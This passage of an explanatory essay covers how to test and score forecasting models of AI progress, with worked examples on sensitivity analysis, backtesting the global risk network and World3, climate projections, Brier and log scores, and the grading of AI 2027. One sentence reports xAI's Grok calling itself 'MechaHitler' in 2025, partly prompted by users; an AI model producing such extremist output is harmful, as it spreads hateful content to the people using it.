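Sensitivity analysis shows which of these disputes matter. In its simplest form, the modeller changes one input, keeps the others fixed and records how much the result changes. The table shows the results for the three-state example, where 35.1% of worlds are in Take-off by year 5 and 53.1% by year 10. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Yearly chance of moving | Usual value | Values tried | In Take-off by year 5 | By year 10 |
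|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Continued to Take-off | 10% | 5% and 15% | 19.3% and 47.8% | 31.9% and 67.2% |
| From Continued to Slowed | 10% | 5% and 15% | 37.9% and 32.6% | 58.5% and 48.6% |
| From Slowed to Continued | 20% | 10% and 30% | 34.4% and 35.7% | 49.7% and 55.5% |
| From Slowed to Take-off | 0% | 5% | 38.2% | 59.9% |

The chance of moving from Continued to Take-off matters most by a wide margin, so a modeller with a week for research should use it on estimating that chance. If the plan ends in year 5, the chance of recovering from a slowdown can be left as a rough guess. It matters more by year 10, because more worlds have had time to slow down and recover.

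The last row replaces a zero with a 5% chance of a sudden breakthrough during a slowdown, which adds almost seven points by year 10. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the positive numbers would miss this effect. Iskandar similarly warns against treating a move as impossible just because nobody has observed it.

Which numbers matter most depends on the range tested for each. If good evidence placed the chance of moving from Continued to Take-off between 9.5% and 10.5%, the odds of slowing down would matter more. Changing one number at a time also misses combinations, such as slowdowns that are both frequent and hard to leave. A modeller can capture these by drawing new values for all the uncertain numbers in each run, then checking how much the spread of results shrinks when one number is fixed.

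Clancy's results show that the ranking can also depend on the question. He compares spending a dollar on science with giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With the superforecasters' death rate, science does 326 times as much good, and with the experts' rate, which is 18 times as high, it does 239 times as much. Replacing his simple model of population and health with a more realistic one cuts the 326 to 68, so the form of the model matters more here than the choice of death rate.

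These figures leave out the value of the future after the present era, which would be lost if humanity went extinct. When that value is included, whether faster science is harmful depends on which group's extinction risk is used. In the more realistic model, the experts' risk makes faster science harmful if that future is worth more than about 95 years of today's global welfare. With the superforecasters' risk, the threshold is about 19,000 years.

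### One draw for each world or one for each year

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of moving from Continued to Take-off at 5%, another puts it at 15%, and the modeller thinks each is equally likely to be right. The simulation can pick one of these numbers for each world and keep it throughout, or pick again every year.

If each world's chance is picked once, 33.6% of worlds are in Take-off by year 5, the average of 19.3% and 47.8%. If the chance is picked again every year, the figure is 35.1%, the same as if the chance were always 10%. By year 10 the gap is wider, with 49.5% against 53.1%. Picking once gives lower figures because the worlds with a 15% chance leave first, like the quick leavers in the merged Slowed state.

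If experts disagree about a yearly chance that is constant but unknown, the modeller should pick one estimate for each simulated world and keep it for every year. Picking again each year averages out the disagreement, because every world then gets a mixture of the experts' views. A yearly pick is right only if the chance varies from year to year, for example with elections or the supply of chips. Many inputs are partly fixed and partly variable. For these, the modeller can draw a long-run level once for each world and add a smaller change each year.

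The same distinction applies to Iskandar's bounds. The range is at least as wide when the matrix can differ at every step as when one unknown matrix applies to all steps. In the three-state example, both ranges by year 5 are 19.3% to 47.8%, because a higher chance of Take-off in any year always raises the total. The ranges can differ when an input raises the result in some years and lowers it in others.

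### Sampling error and input error

Random sampling adds much less uncertainty than the disagreement between the two experts, which accounts for 28.5 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, the estimate of 35.1% by year 5 has a sampling error of about 0.9 points either way. Reducing that error to 0.1 points would take about 875,000 runs.

*AI Futures* (2024), an unsigned online study separate from the AI Futures Model, reports 1.3 billion simulated futures and a 63.9% chance that authoritarian control replaces democracy. Running that many simulations can make the sampling error tiny, but it doesn't test the assumptions behind the 63.9%.

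A modeller should therefore publish the complete transition matrix along with the resulting percentage and the number of runs. The matrix should come with the source of each number, and the prior for any number that came from a count. It should also show which zeros mean "impossible" and which mean "never observed". If experts supplied the numbers, the modeller should include the exact questions and the individual answers, since a median hides disagreements like the one in the tournament. The description of the simulation should state which inputs stay fixed within a world and which change each year. Publishing the code would let readers check all this.

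The results should include the range across plausible inputs, a table like the one above, and the point at which the decision changes. Clancy does the last of these well. Leaving aside the loss of the long-run future, he finds that faster science is worthwhile unless the extra yearly chance of death exceeds about 0.13% to 0.15%, and both groups' figures are well below that. In the three-state example, suppose a safeguard is worthwhile only if the chance of Take-off by year 5 is above 25%. That threshold corresponds to a yearly chance of moving from Continued to Take-off of about 6.7%, so a reader who doubts the 10% only has to judge whether the true figure is above or below 6.7%.

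## Testing the model on the past

A simulation can still be bad after the modeller has settled its rules and numbers, because the program may not follow the rules or the rules may describe the world badly. Engineers call checking the program for mistakes verification and comparing the model with the world validation. A model needs both checks, because a program can follow bad rules perfectly.

### Checking the code

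The three-state example is easy to check because the matrix gives the exact answer. Suppose a programmer draws one random number to decide whether a world in Continued slows and, if it doesn't, a second to decide whether it takes off. Both draws use the correct 10%, but only 90% of worlds reach the second draw, so the simulated chance of Take-off is 9%. By year 10 the simulation has 49.5% of worlds in Take-off instead of 53.1%. In 10,000 runs the gap is about 360 worlds, roughly seven times the usual sampling error, so comparing the result with the matrix reveals the mistake. In 100 runs the sampling error is about five percentage points, and the programmer would probably miss it.

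Larger models seldom have an exact answer, but the modeller can switch parts off until the simplified model has one. For example, if the chance of entering Take-off is set to zero, no simulated world should ever reach it. Another programmer can also rebuild the model from its written description. If the two versions give different results, one of them has a bug or the description is ambiguous.

Outsiders often find mistakes that the builders missed. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal examined the simulation code behind the *AI 2027* forecast. The forecasters agreed to fix a few errors and offered titotal a $500 bounty, but rejected the critique's main conclusions. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had already worked with the same code and had missed several of the problems titotal found.

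### Three traps in backtesting

A backtest runs a model from a past date and compares its output with what then happened. A fair test uses only the data and judgements available at that date. The modeller should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing changes. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat that rule.

Model builders find it very hard to forget the outcome. Someone who builds a model "as of 2010" today knows that AI systems learned to write software. Even if they use no data from after 2010, they will probably include computing power as a factor and leave out others that turned out not to matter. Simulated expert panels, such as the one Ross and Ross used, have a worse form of this problem, because the AI model simulating the experts was probably trained on accounts of the years it is supposed to predict.

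A short record can also fail to distinguish between models. Suppose the world has stayed in Continued for four years. With constant odds, the chance of that history is 80% × 80% × 80% × 80%, or 41.0%. If the chance of Take-off instead rises by 4 points with every year of progress, the chance of that history is 86% × 82% × 78% × 74%, or 40.7%. Four years of evidence therefore barely separate the two models, although their forecasts for year 10 differ by more than 17 points. Ten years in Continued would favour constant odds by about six to one.

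The last problem is that Take-off has no precedent. The historical record can show that Take-off is not common, but it can't be used to test what a model predicts once Take-off begins. A model may reproduce decades of ordinary progress very well because its rules for Take-off, the part that matters most, had no effect during those decades.

### Fifty risks and thirteen years of news

One model of changing states has been compared unusually thoroughly with past events. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) uses a World Economic Forum report based on a survey of more than 1,000 experts about 50 global risks, including terrorism, water shortages and financial crises. In the model, each risk is either active or inactive in any month. The state of the world is the set of active risks, so there are 2^50 possible states, about a quadrillion.

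A transition matrix of that size is impractical, so the model uses three fitted numbers instead. The experts had rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each risk was to occur within ten years. Szymanski and colleagues converted each average rating L to a number between 0 and 1, p = (L − 1)/4, and used p in three formulas.

| What can happen in one month | Chance | If rated 2 | If rated 3 | If rated 4 |
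|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inactive risk starts on its own | 1 − (1 − p)^0.00304 | 0.09% | 0.21% | 0.42% |
| One active linked risk sets it off | 1 − (1 − p)^0.00117 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.16% |
| An active risk continues | 1 − (1 − p)^3.56 | 64% | 92% | 99.3% |

Two risks are linked if at least one expert named them as an influential pair, which gave 515 links, or about 21 per risk. An inactive risk rated 3 and linked to five active risks has about a 0.6% chance of starting in a given month, and two-thirds of that chance comes from the links. The same rating sets how long a risk lasts. On average, a risk rated 2 stays active for under three months and a risk rated 4 for more than eleven years. This is a strong assumption, because the experts were asked about likelihood, not duration.

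To fit the exponents, Szymanski and colleagues searched news, academic articles and Wikipedia and marked each risk as active or inactive in each of the 156 months from January 2000 to December 2012, which gave 7,800 data points. They then looked for the exponents that made this record most probable. For each risk and month, the model gives a probability to what happened. The log-likelihood, their measure of fit, is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

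| Version of the model | Fitted numbers | Uses expert ratings | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: risks can set each other off | 3 | Yes | −415.6 |
| Disconnected: risks don't interact | 2 | Yes | −420.1 |
| Disconnected, with p as the ten-year chance | 1 | Yes | about −420.2 |
| Uniform: every risk has the same odds | 3 | No | −437.1 |

The preprint is missing some of the minus signs, which Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2015) restored in the version published under the same title in *Scientific Reports*.

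The network version scores 4.5 points higher than the disconnected one, so the record is about 90 times as probable under it. An extra fitted number never makes the fit worse, but the standard test allows for this and shows that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if risks had no influence on one another. The gain is tiny for each of the 7,750 monthly transitions, because most risks stay as they are in most months. The typical probability that the model gives to what happened rises from 94.72% to 94.78%.

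Szymanski and colleagues also refitted the model ten times with random changes to the experts' ratings. The best log-likelihood moved by up to 1%, which they call small compared with the differences between models. But 1% of 415.6 is 4.2 points, almost as much as the gap between the network and disconnected versions. The network version may still have scored better every time, since the same noise would shift both scores.

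The ratings improve the fit much more than the links do. Without the ratings, the fit is 17 points worse, even though the uniform version has more fitted parameters than the disconnected one. Szymanski and colleagues found that the simplest formula, with p as the chance that a risk starts within ten years, fits almost as well as the best disconnected version. They conclude that the experts gave a "nearly perfect forecast".

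The dates don't support that conclusion. The ratings appeared in the Forum's 2013 report and concerned the coming decade, while the event data ended in December 2012. The experts had just lived through a financial crisis and a decade of terrorism when they judged which risks were likely and which were linked. The good fit shows that their ratings agree with the recent past. To show foresight, ratings from 2000 would have to fit the events that followed.

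The simulations also go far beyond the record. The network version has 13.8 risks active on average, compared with 10.8 without links, and severe income disparity is active 90% of the time. A chain of risks that begins with a water crisis has more than a 1% chance of lasting over 800 years, a figure that thirteen years of news can't confirm or refute.

### The group's later tests

*Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model* (Lin, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from the same group, tests the fitting method on an invented city of 56 houses, where fires start by themselves or spread from neighbours. The group simulated fires with known probabilities, applied the method to the simulated records and compared its estimates with the true values. The typical error shrank with the square root of the length of the record, so halving the error takes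 a record four times as long. For the risk network, that would mean 52 years of data instead of 13.

Lin and colleagues also found that two errors tend to offset each other. The record shows when a house catches fire but not why, so the procedure can overestimate the odds of self-started fires, underestimate the odds of spreading, and still get the total about right. This matters for the risk network because the evidence that one risk sets off another depends on telling self-started fires from those that spread.

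This kind of recovery test is a form of verification. It shows that the procedure finds the right numbers when the model's assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether they hold in the real world.

Refitting the model on newer data gave quite different exponents. Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point*, extended the events to August 2017 and used the Forum's 2017 list of 30 risks. The exponent for a risk starting on its own rose from 0.00304 to 0.00528, and the one for spreading rose from 0.00117 to 0.00303. The exponent for continuing fell from 3.56 to 2.50, which cuts the average duration of a risk rated 3 from about twelve months to under six. Part of the change must come from the new list and relabelling older events, so it is unclear how much the world changed. Severe income disparity, the most harmful risk in the 2013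 study, was no longer on the list after 2014.

Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of threats in the global risk network*, fitted the model separately for each year from 2013 to 2017 and repeated the recovery test with 125 artificial records for each. After they set aside the worst third of the results, the estimated odds of starting were within 12.5% to 20% of the true values, depending on the year. The changes between the 2013 and 2017 fits are several times larger than these errors.

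They also ran each fitted model 12 months beyond its data, and the worst result was about 20% off. However, that figure compares simulations using the original parameters with simulations using the re-estimated ones. They had already collected the real events of 2013 to 2016, so they could have run the 2013 model forward and checked it against them. They did compare the yearly fits with the record in general terms, and both showed economic risks fading after 2014. But this was not an independent test, because the fits used those events and the later ratings came from experts who had watched the recovery.

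Another of their comparisons favours the network model for a doubtful reason. To cover every month of the 2000–2012 record, the band around the average simulation had to extend 1.82 standard deviations on each side for the network version and 2.67 for the disconnected one. (They call the first figure 47% smaller, but it is 32% smaller.) In the long-run simulations, the network version has a standard deviation of 3.7 active risks, against 2.7 for the disconnected version, and a model with a wider spread needs fewer standard deviations to cover the same points. They argue that a month 2.67 deviations from the average would be very unlikely, but in 156 independent months about one should be that far out. Real months aren't independent, because active risks tend to persist, so the comparison is weak evidence for either model.

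The way the group labelled the months also limits the test. A yearly statistic, such as Amazon deforestation, fills twelve monthly entries with one observation, so the 7,800 entries contain far fewer independent observations. The group counts hurricane seasons as active from May to December every year, and constant monthly odds can't reproduce that regular pattern.

Niu, Korniss and Szymanski (2019) made a more independent check of the links between risks in *Supervised Learning of the Global Risk Network Activation from Media Event Reports*. They built a second network of 29 risks from news summaries on Wikipedia, linking two risks when events of both kinds belonged to the same story. In the 2004 hurricane season, for example, a flood in Virginia and an evacuation in Cuba linked extreme weather to large-scale migration. The experts' network had 170 links and the Wikipedia network had 224,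 and 121 links appeared in both.

Chance alone would produce much of that overlap. The 29 risks form 406 possible pairs, and Wikipedia links 55% of them, so 170 links placed at random would match about 94. The experts did better than chance, but two events appearing in the same story doesn't mean that one caused the other.

### What AI progress models can test

AI forecasters have less past data to test their models on. In his note for METR, Kwa says he would like to backtest his eight-parameter model on data from before 2026 but that this is probably not feasible. The model's main effect is that AI does a growing share of AI research, and AI did very little of it before 2025. A test on earlier data would mostly check the growth of computing power and the steady improvement of software.

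In the discussion of the note, Kwa proposed a narrower test. A model should at least reproduce how much AI sped up research at the start of 2025 and at the start of 2026. For 2026 he used a speed-up of 1.6, which he understood to be the AI Futures Project's figure. Under his assumptions, this means that AI did 37.5% of the work. He assumed that it did at most 20% a year earlier. The ratio of automated to remaining work then grew from at most 0.25 to 0.6, or at least 2.4-fold in a year. Kwa argued that this rapid growth is evidence against the slowest forecasts, such as an Automated Coder in 2049.

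If the ratio kept growing 2.4-fold a year, AI would do 95% of the work after about four years. But the inputs were guesses, and small changes to them shift the result a lot. A member of the AI Futures team replied that the 1.6 should have been 1.8, which shortens the time to under three years. Keeping 1.6 but assuming that AI did 10% of the work at the start of 2025, not 20%, gives about two years. The same person doubted that anyone knew enough about the present speed-up, or the shape of its trend, for the test to narrow the forecasts much. Both agreed that better data might change this by the end of 2026.

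The AI Futures forecasters later did something close to this test when they filtered their simulated worlds by METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. But the same estimate can't also be used to test the filtered model, because the filtering already relied on it.

The AI Futures Project has also compared *AI 2027* with later events, and in August 2026 it put the real pace at about 70% to 90% of the pace in the story. The story came out in April 2025, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit those events, which makes the comparison better evidence than a backtest. But the comparison tests only the pace of one storyline, and the forecasters have since replaced the equations behind it.

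The dispute over titotal's critique was partly over how closely a forecast must match the past. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerned the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. One of the forecasters later explained that a curve on a published graph made each doubling 15% shorter than the last, a figure chosen so that the curve reached superhuman coding at roughly the right date. Such a curve also implies how long earlier doublings took. If the next doubling takes five months, the previous six took about 55 months in total, compared with 30 months at a steady pace.

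That difference is large enough to test, but the record is ambiguous because the faster growth of horizons since 2024 could be a single jump. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demanded too close a match with the past in several places. That is fair for a rough illustration, but a poor match is a serious objection when the forecast depends on the shape of the curve.

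A better record may be possible. Kwa suggests running controlled trials of the speed-up at several dates, and giving older AI models the tasks for which people now use newer ones. Testing the older models could recover part of the history that nobody measured at the time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that companies will report some details of automation under their own safety commitments and new laws, but it also cites work by Ho and Whitfill that found problems with both the existing data and the models.

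For now, Sarma and colleagues point out, the most useful evidence, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belongs to the companies. Much of the public evidence comes from the companies' own researchers, who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. A backtest should therefore compare a model with both the pace of progress and the share of work that AI does.

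### The Limits to Growth, fifty years on

Researchers in older modelling traditions have had more time to check their models. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, industry, food, resources and pollution to 2100. In its "standard run", growth continues until resources run short, and then industry and population collapse during the 21st century. Other runs assumed more resources, rapid technological progress, or deliberate limits on population and consumption.

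Graham Turner's *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008) tested three of the runs against data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted well, but the runs with rapid technology and with deliberate limits did not. Many readers took this as evidence that the world was heading for collapse.

Gaya Herrington (2021) repeated the exercise with newer data in *Update to Limits to Growth*, adding a run with twice the initial resources. The closest matches were now that run, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the rapid-technology run, which ends in milder declines. The standard run was no longer among the best two. The run with deliberate limits fitted worst, but the differences between runs were often small, and the four runs diverge much more after 2020.

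The data available to Turner were therefore poor evidence about which future lay ahead, because two runs that differ only in the initial stock of resources look alike until the smaller stock starts to run out. A close match over 30 years supports what the runs share, mostly continued growth, but gives little support to the collapse that occurs in only some of them.

A modeller can find out in advance when a test will become informative by simulating the scenarios and noting the year when the gap between them first exceeds the errors in the data.

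### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

Climate researchers have a good way to work out why a projection missed. They check the model separately from the assumptions fed into it. A climate model calculates how the planet responds to greenhouse gases and other influences, but researchers have to assume how those influences will change. If a projection shows too much warming, the model may have overestimated the response, or emissions may have grown more slowly than assumed.

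Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. They first compared warming over time, and ten of the 17 were consistent with observations. They then divided the warming by the change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. This largely removes the effect of mistakes about future emissions, and 14 of the 17 were consistent on this measure.

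James Hansen's 1988 projection shows the difference between errors in a model's inputs and errors in its response to them. Its middle scenario warmed about 50% more than the world did, largely because it assumed too much growth in methane and ozone-depleting gases, but its warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations. In a hypothetical case, a model assumes 1.5 units of forcing and projects 0.9°C of warming, while the world gets 1 unit and warms by 0.6°C. The projection is 50% too high, but both ratios are 0.6°C per unit.

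The method works because scientists can estimate the actual forcing afterwards. AI progress models allow a similar separation, since computing power and research staff are inputs and software progress is a result. Years from now, a modeller could rerun an old version with the real figures for computing power and staff, and attribute the remaining error to the equations. This would require companies to disclose those figures or outsiders to estimate them well.

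Models in which governments can intervene should also be rerun with the policies that governments actually adopted, because a wrong guess about politics can hide an error in the equations. In the invented example of a cap on AI development, AI does 99% of the research by autumn 2031 without a cap and by 2033 with one, and the average forecast is around the end of 2032. If no government imposed a cap and AI reached 99% at the end of 2032, the average forecast would look almost perfect, but a rerun without the cap would show that the model reached 99% more than a year too early.

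## Scoring the model as events arrive

A modeller can also publish a model and wait to see what happens, but one history is weak evidence about a rare event. In one version of the three-state example, the odds of Take-off are constant, and in the other they rise with every year of progress. By year 5, 64.9% of simulated worlds in the constant version and 61.9% in the rising version have not reached Take-off. If the real world hasn't reached it either, the evidence favours constant odds by 1.05 to 1. If it still hasn't by year 10, when the shares are 46.9% and 29.3%, the evidence favours constant odds by 1.6 to 1. A modeller who initially thought the two versions equally likely would then be 51% confident in constant odds after five years and 62% after ten.

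An actual Take-off would add only a little more evidence. The chance that it first happens in year 5 is 4.9% under constant odds and 9.2% under rising odds, so a Take-off that year would favour rising odds by 1.9 to 1. A modeller who wants odds of 20 to 1 before choosing a version would need more than 60 worlds if none had a Take-off by year 5.

The remedy is to have the model make many smaller, dated predictions and to score them every year. For example, Lifland and colleagues' model had assigned a chance of less than 4% to the speed-up they inferred from METR's estimate in November 2026. If the estimate is right, a rival model that had assigned it 40% would have gained an advantage of at least ten to one from this single observation.

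### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A forecast needs a date and a numerical probability before anyone can score it. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, on a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. His forecast lacks a numerical probability.

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 for a forecast that was certain and right, and more negative for worse forecasts. The forecasting site Metaculus ranks AI models with a score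 based on it.

According to *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. None did, so his forecast's Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36, and its logarithmic score is ln 0.4, or −0.92.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that he gave a 7% chance that an AI would solve one of the problems by December 2027. An AI seems to have done so in September 2026, but formal validation of the proof could take several years. If the proof stands, Todd's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of −2.66. If it fails and no other AI succeeds in time, the scores are 0.005 and −0.07.

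Both scores reward honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. If the score were the unsquared difference, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

The logarithmic score is more useful than the Brier score for rare changes of state because it distinguishes more clearly between small probabilities. If an event happens that one model had put at 10% and another at 1%, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, while their logarithmic scores are −2.30 and −4.61. However, a model's logarithmic score is minus infinity if an event happens that it had put at 0%. The three-state example gives a world in Slowed no chance of entering Take-off within a year, so a single move of that kind would leave its total at minus infinity, however well it predicted everything else.

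### Keeping a yearly record

A modeller can score the three-state example by recording each year's state and taking the logarithm of the probability the model had given it. The table does this for an invented five-year record that starts in the Continued state. The last column is for a simple comparison model that gives a 90% chance to the previous year's state and 5% to each of the other two.

| Year | State judged | Constant odds | Rising odds | Simple rule |
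|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continued | 80% (−0.22) | 86% (−0.15) | 90% (−0.11) |
| 2 | Continued | 80% (−0.22) | 82% (−0.20) | 90% (−0.11) |
| 3 | Slowed | 10% (−2.30) | 10% (−2.30) | 5% (−3.00) |
| 4 | Continued | 20% (−1.61) | 20% (−1.61) | 5% (−3.00) |
| 5 | Continued | 80% (−0.22) | 74% (−0.30) | 90% (−0.11) |
| Total score | | −4.58 | −4.56 | −6.31 |

The difference between two totals is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the scores convert into odds. Both versions of the example beat the simple rule by more than five to one. The two versions differ by only 0.02, or odds of 1.02 to 1 in favour of the one with rising odds. Years 3 and 4 make up most of each total, but both versions give the same odds of entering and leaving a slowdown, so only years that begin in Continued and end in Continued or Take-off can distinguish them.

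The record should include the date of each judgement and the figures behind it, because later evidence can change a label. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but the scores no longer fit that pattern when Anthropic's internal models are included. A year that looked like Continued at the time may therefore need a new label months later. A modeller can keep both labels and score the model against the one in place after a fixed delay, such as six months.

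Smaller predictions are most useful where the models disagree. Suppose one model gives each of a series of events a 70% chance, a rival gives 60%, and 70% is right. It takes about 140 events, on average, for the evidence to favour the better model by 20 to 1. If the models say 80% and 50%, and 80% is right, it takes about 16. These figures assume the events are independent, but AI test scores tend to rise together, so a dozen forecasts about different tests provide less evidence than a dozen about unrelated things.

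A modeller should also report the score for each input alongside the total, because a good total can hide a large error in one input. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on years-old AI forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Their forecasts were close on company spending and the price of computing power, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year gives a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% a year gives a 243-fold one.

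### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* gives dates but no probabilities for most of its numbers, so its writers grade it by speed. They check whether events are roughly following the scenario, estimate how fast they are moving through it, and shift the rest of the forecast to match. A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as the scenario.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, has the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasting through 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030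 because it expected slower growth in computing power and staff.

| Measure | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon | A central path from the project's 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
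| 80% time horizon | The path on the published graph, which contained an error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The 65% depends on how the project averaged the 15 predictions. Seven were about computing power, so it averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction once gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project's choice is reasonable because its main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of computing power produces. But at 84%, the takeoff would run from about May 2027 to July 2028, ending almost a year earlier than at 65%.

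An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found a faster pace. It found that everything the story dated to August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Five months of the story therefore took six months, about 83% of the predicted pace, though according to the check these predictions were the easiest to verify.

Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 did well. As predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, but few people used them. Coding agents became much more autonomous but stayed unreliable. The story overestimated the leading company's advantage, putting it at three to nine months, while AI Futures Project now estimates zero to two months. The story also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had asked it.

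Some predictions were too vague to grade. One reader objected that the story said AI companies update their models "frequently" but gave no rate. Another noted that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from their dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the miss on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Their largest error was on a survey measure of how much the public notices AI. They judged the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. They found no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, as the next section described, and doubted that any leading company had reached the level of security in the story.

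Later evidence moved closer to the scenario in *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that AI's speed-up of research was about five months ahead of the scenario, although the same measure had been well behind it in the early-2026 grading. Todd compares the $38 billion in yearly revenue that the scenario gave its leading company for September 2026 with about $65 billion at Anthropic. Naam argues instead that the gap between such forecasts and real work inside companies is growing every month. A grading should list its measures separately, because revenue and test scores can be ahead of a scenario while the length of real tasks is behind it.

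Political forecasts have a poorer record than technical ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical forecasts held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning and the size of the largest training run of 2024, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts did not. Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on, and adds that methods for extending technical trends often give wrong answers about it. A simulation in which governments can cap AI development depends most on political forecasts.

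### Checks on forecasting panels

Many models take their numbers from expert panels, so the panels need scoring too. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

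The comparison needs care because the test's problems change over time. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025, and the institute warns that scores on later sets may be lower. The question will still resolve at 33% or more, so the 14% forecast was too low. According to a reader's comment under the post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, none more than one each. With 15 problems, each is worth almost seven percentage points, and five successes are consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

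Todd, a panel member, gives 53% as the best score by the end of 2025. Solving eight of 15 problems would give that score, so a stronger model may have taken the same test, but the two figures could also come from different sets of problems. Panel questions should therefore name the problem set, the date and the source of the score.

The panel's forecasts were also too low on other measures. Most members expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April. Todd's forecasts were too low on the programming test and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September. He and most of the panel were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

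Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends. A model with changing states gives each pace its own probability. Its average forecast may still lie halfway, but its range covers both paces, and each new result shifts probability between them.

The errors go in both directions. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that AI Futures Project cites, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Raising every forecast by the same amount would have made the benchmark forecast worse.

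Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher test scores. But someone who thinks the tests are poor guides to real ability can expect high scores and still expect human-level AI to come late. Scoring that person's test forecasts would give no evidence about whether they are right on when human-level AI will arrive.

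### What spoils a test

A benchmark can no longer track AI progress once models reach the top of its range. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current set of tasks. AI Futures Project had planned to use horizons to judge whether progress was on the *AI 2027* schedule, which implied an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. METR's current tasks can't show whether a model has reached that horizon.

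A reading of "more than 16 hours" is still evidence, but weaker than an exact figure. The modeller scores each model on the probability it assigned to all values above 16 hours. If one model assigned 90% and another 95%, the reading favours the second by only 1.06 to 1, even if their forecasts differed sharply on whether the true figure would be 20 hours or 200. The modeller should replace a test well before scores approach its upper limit, and run the old and new tests side by side for a year so that the record has no gap.

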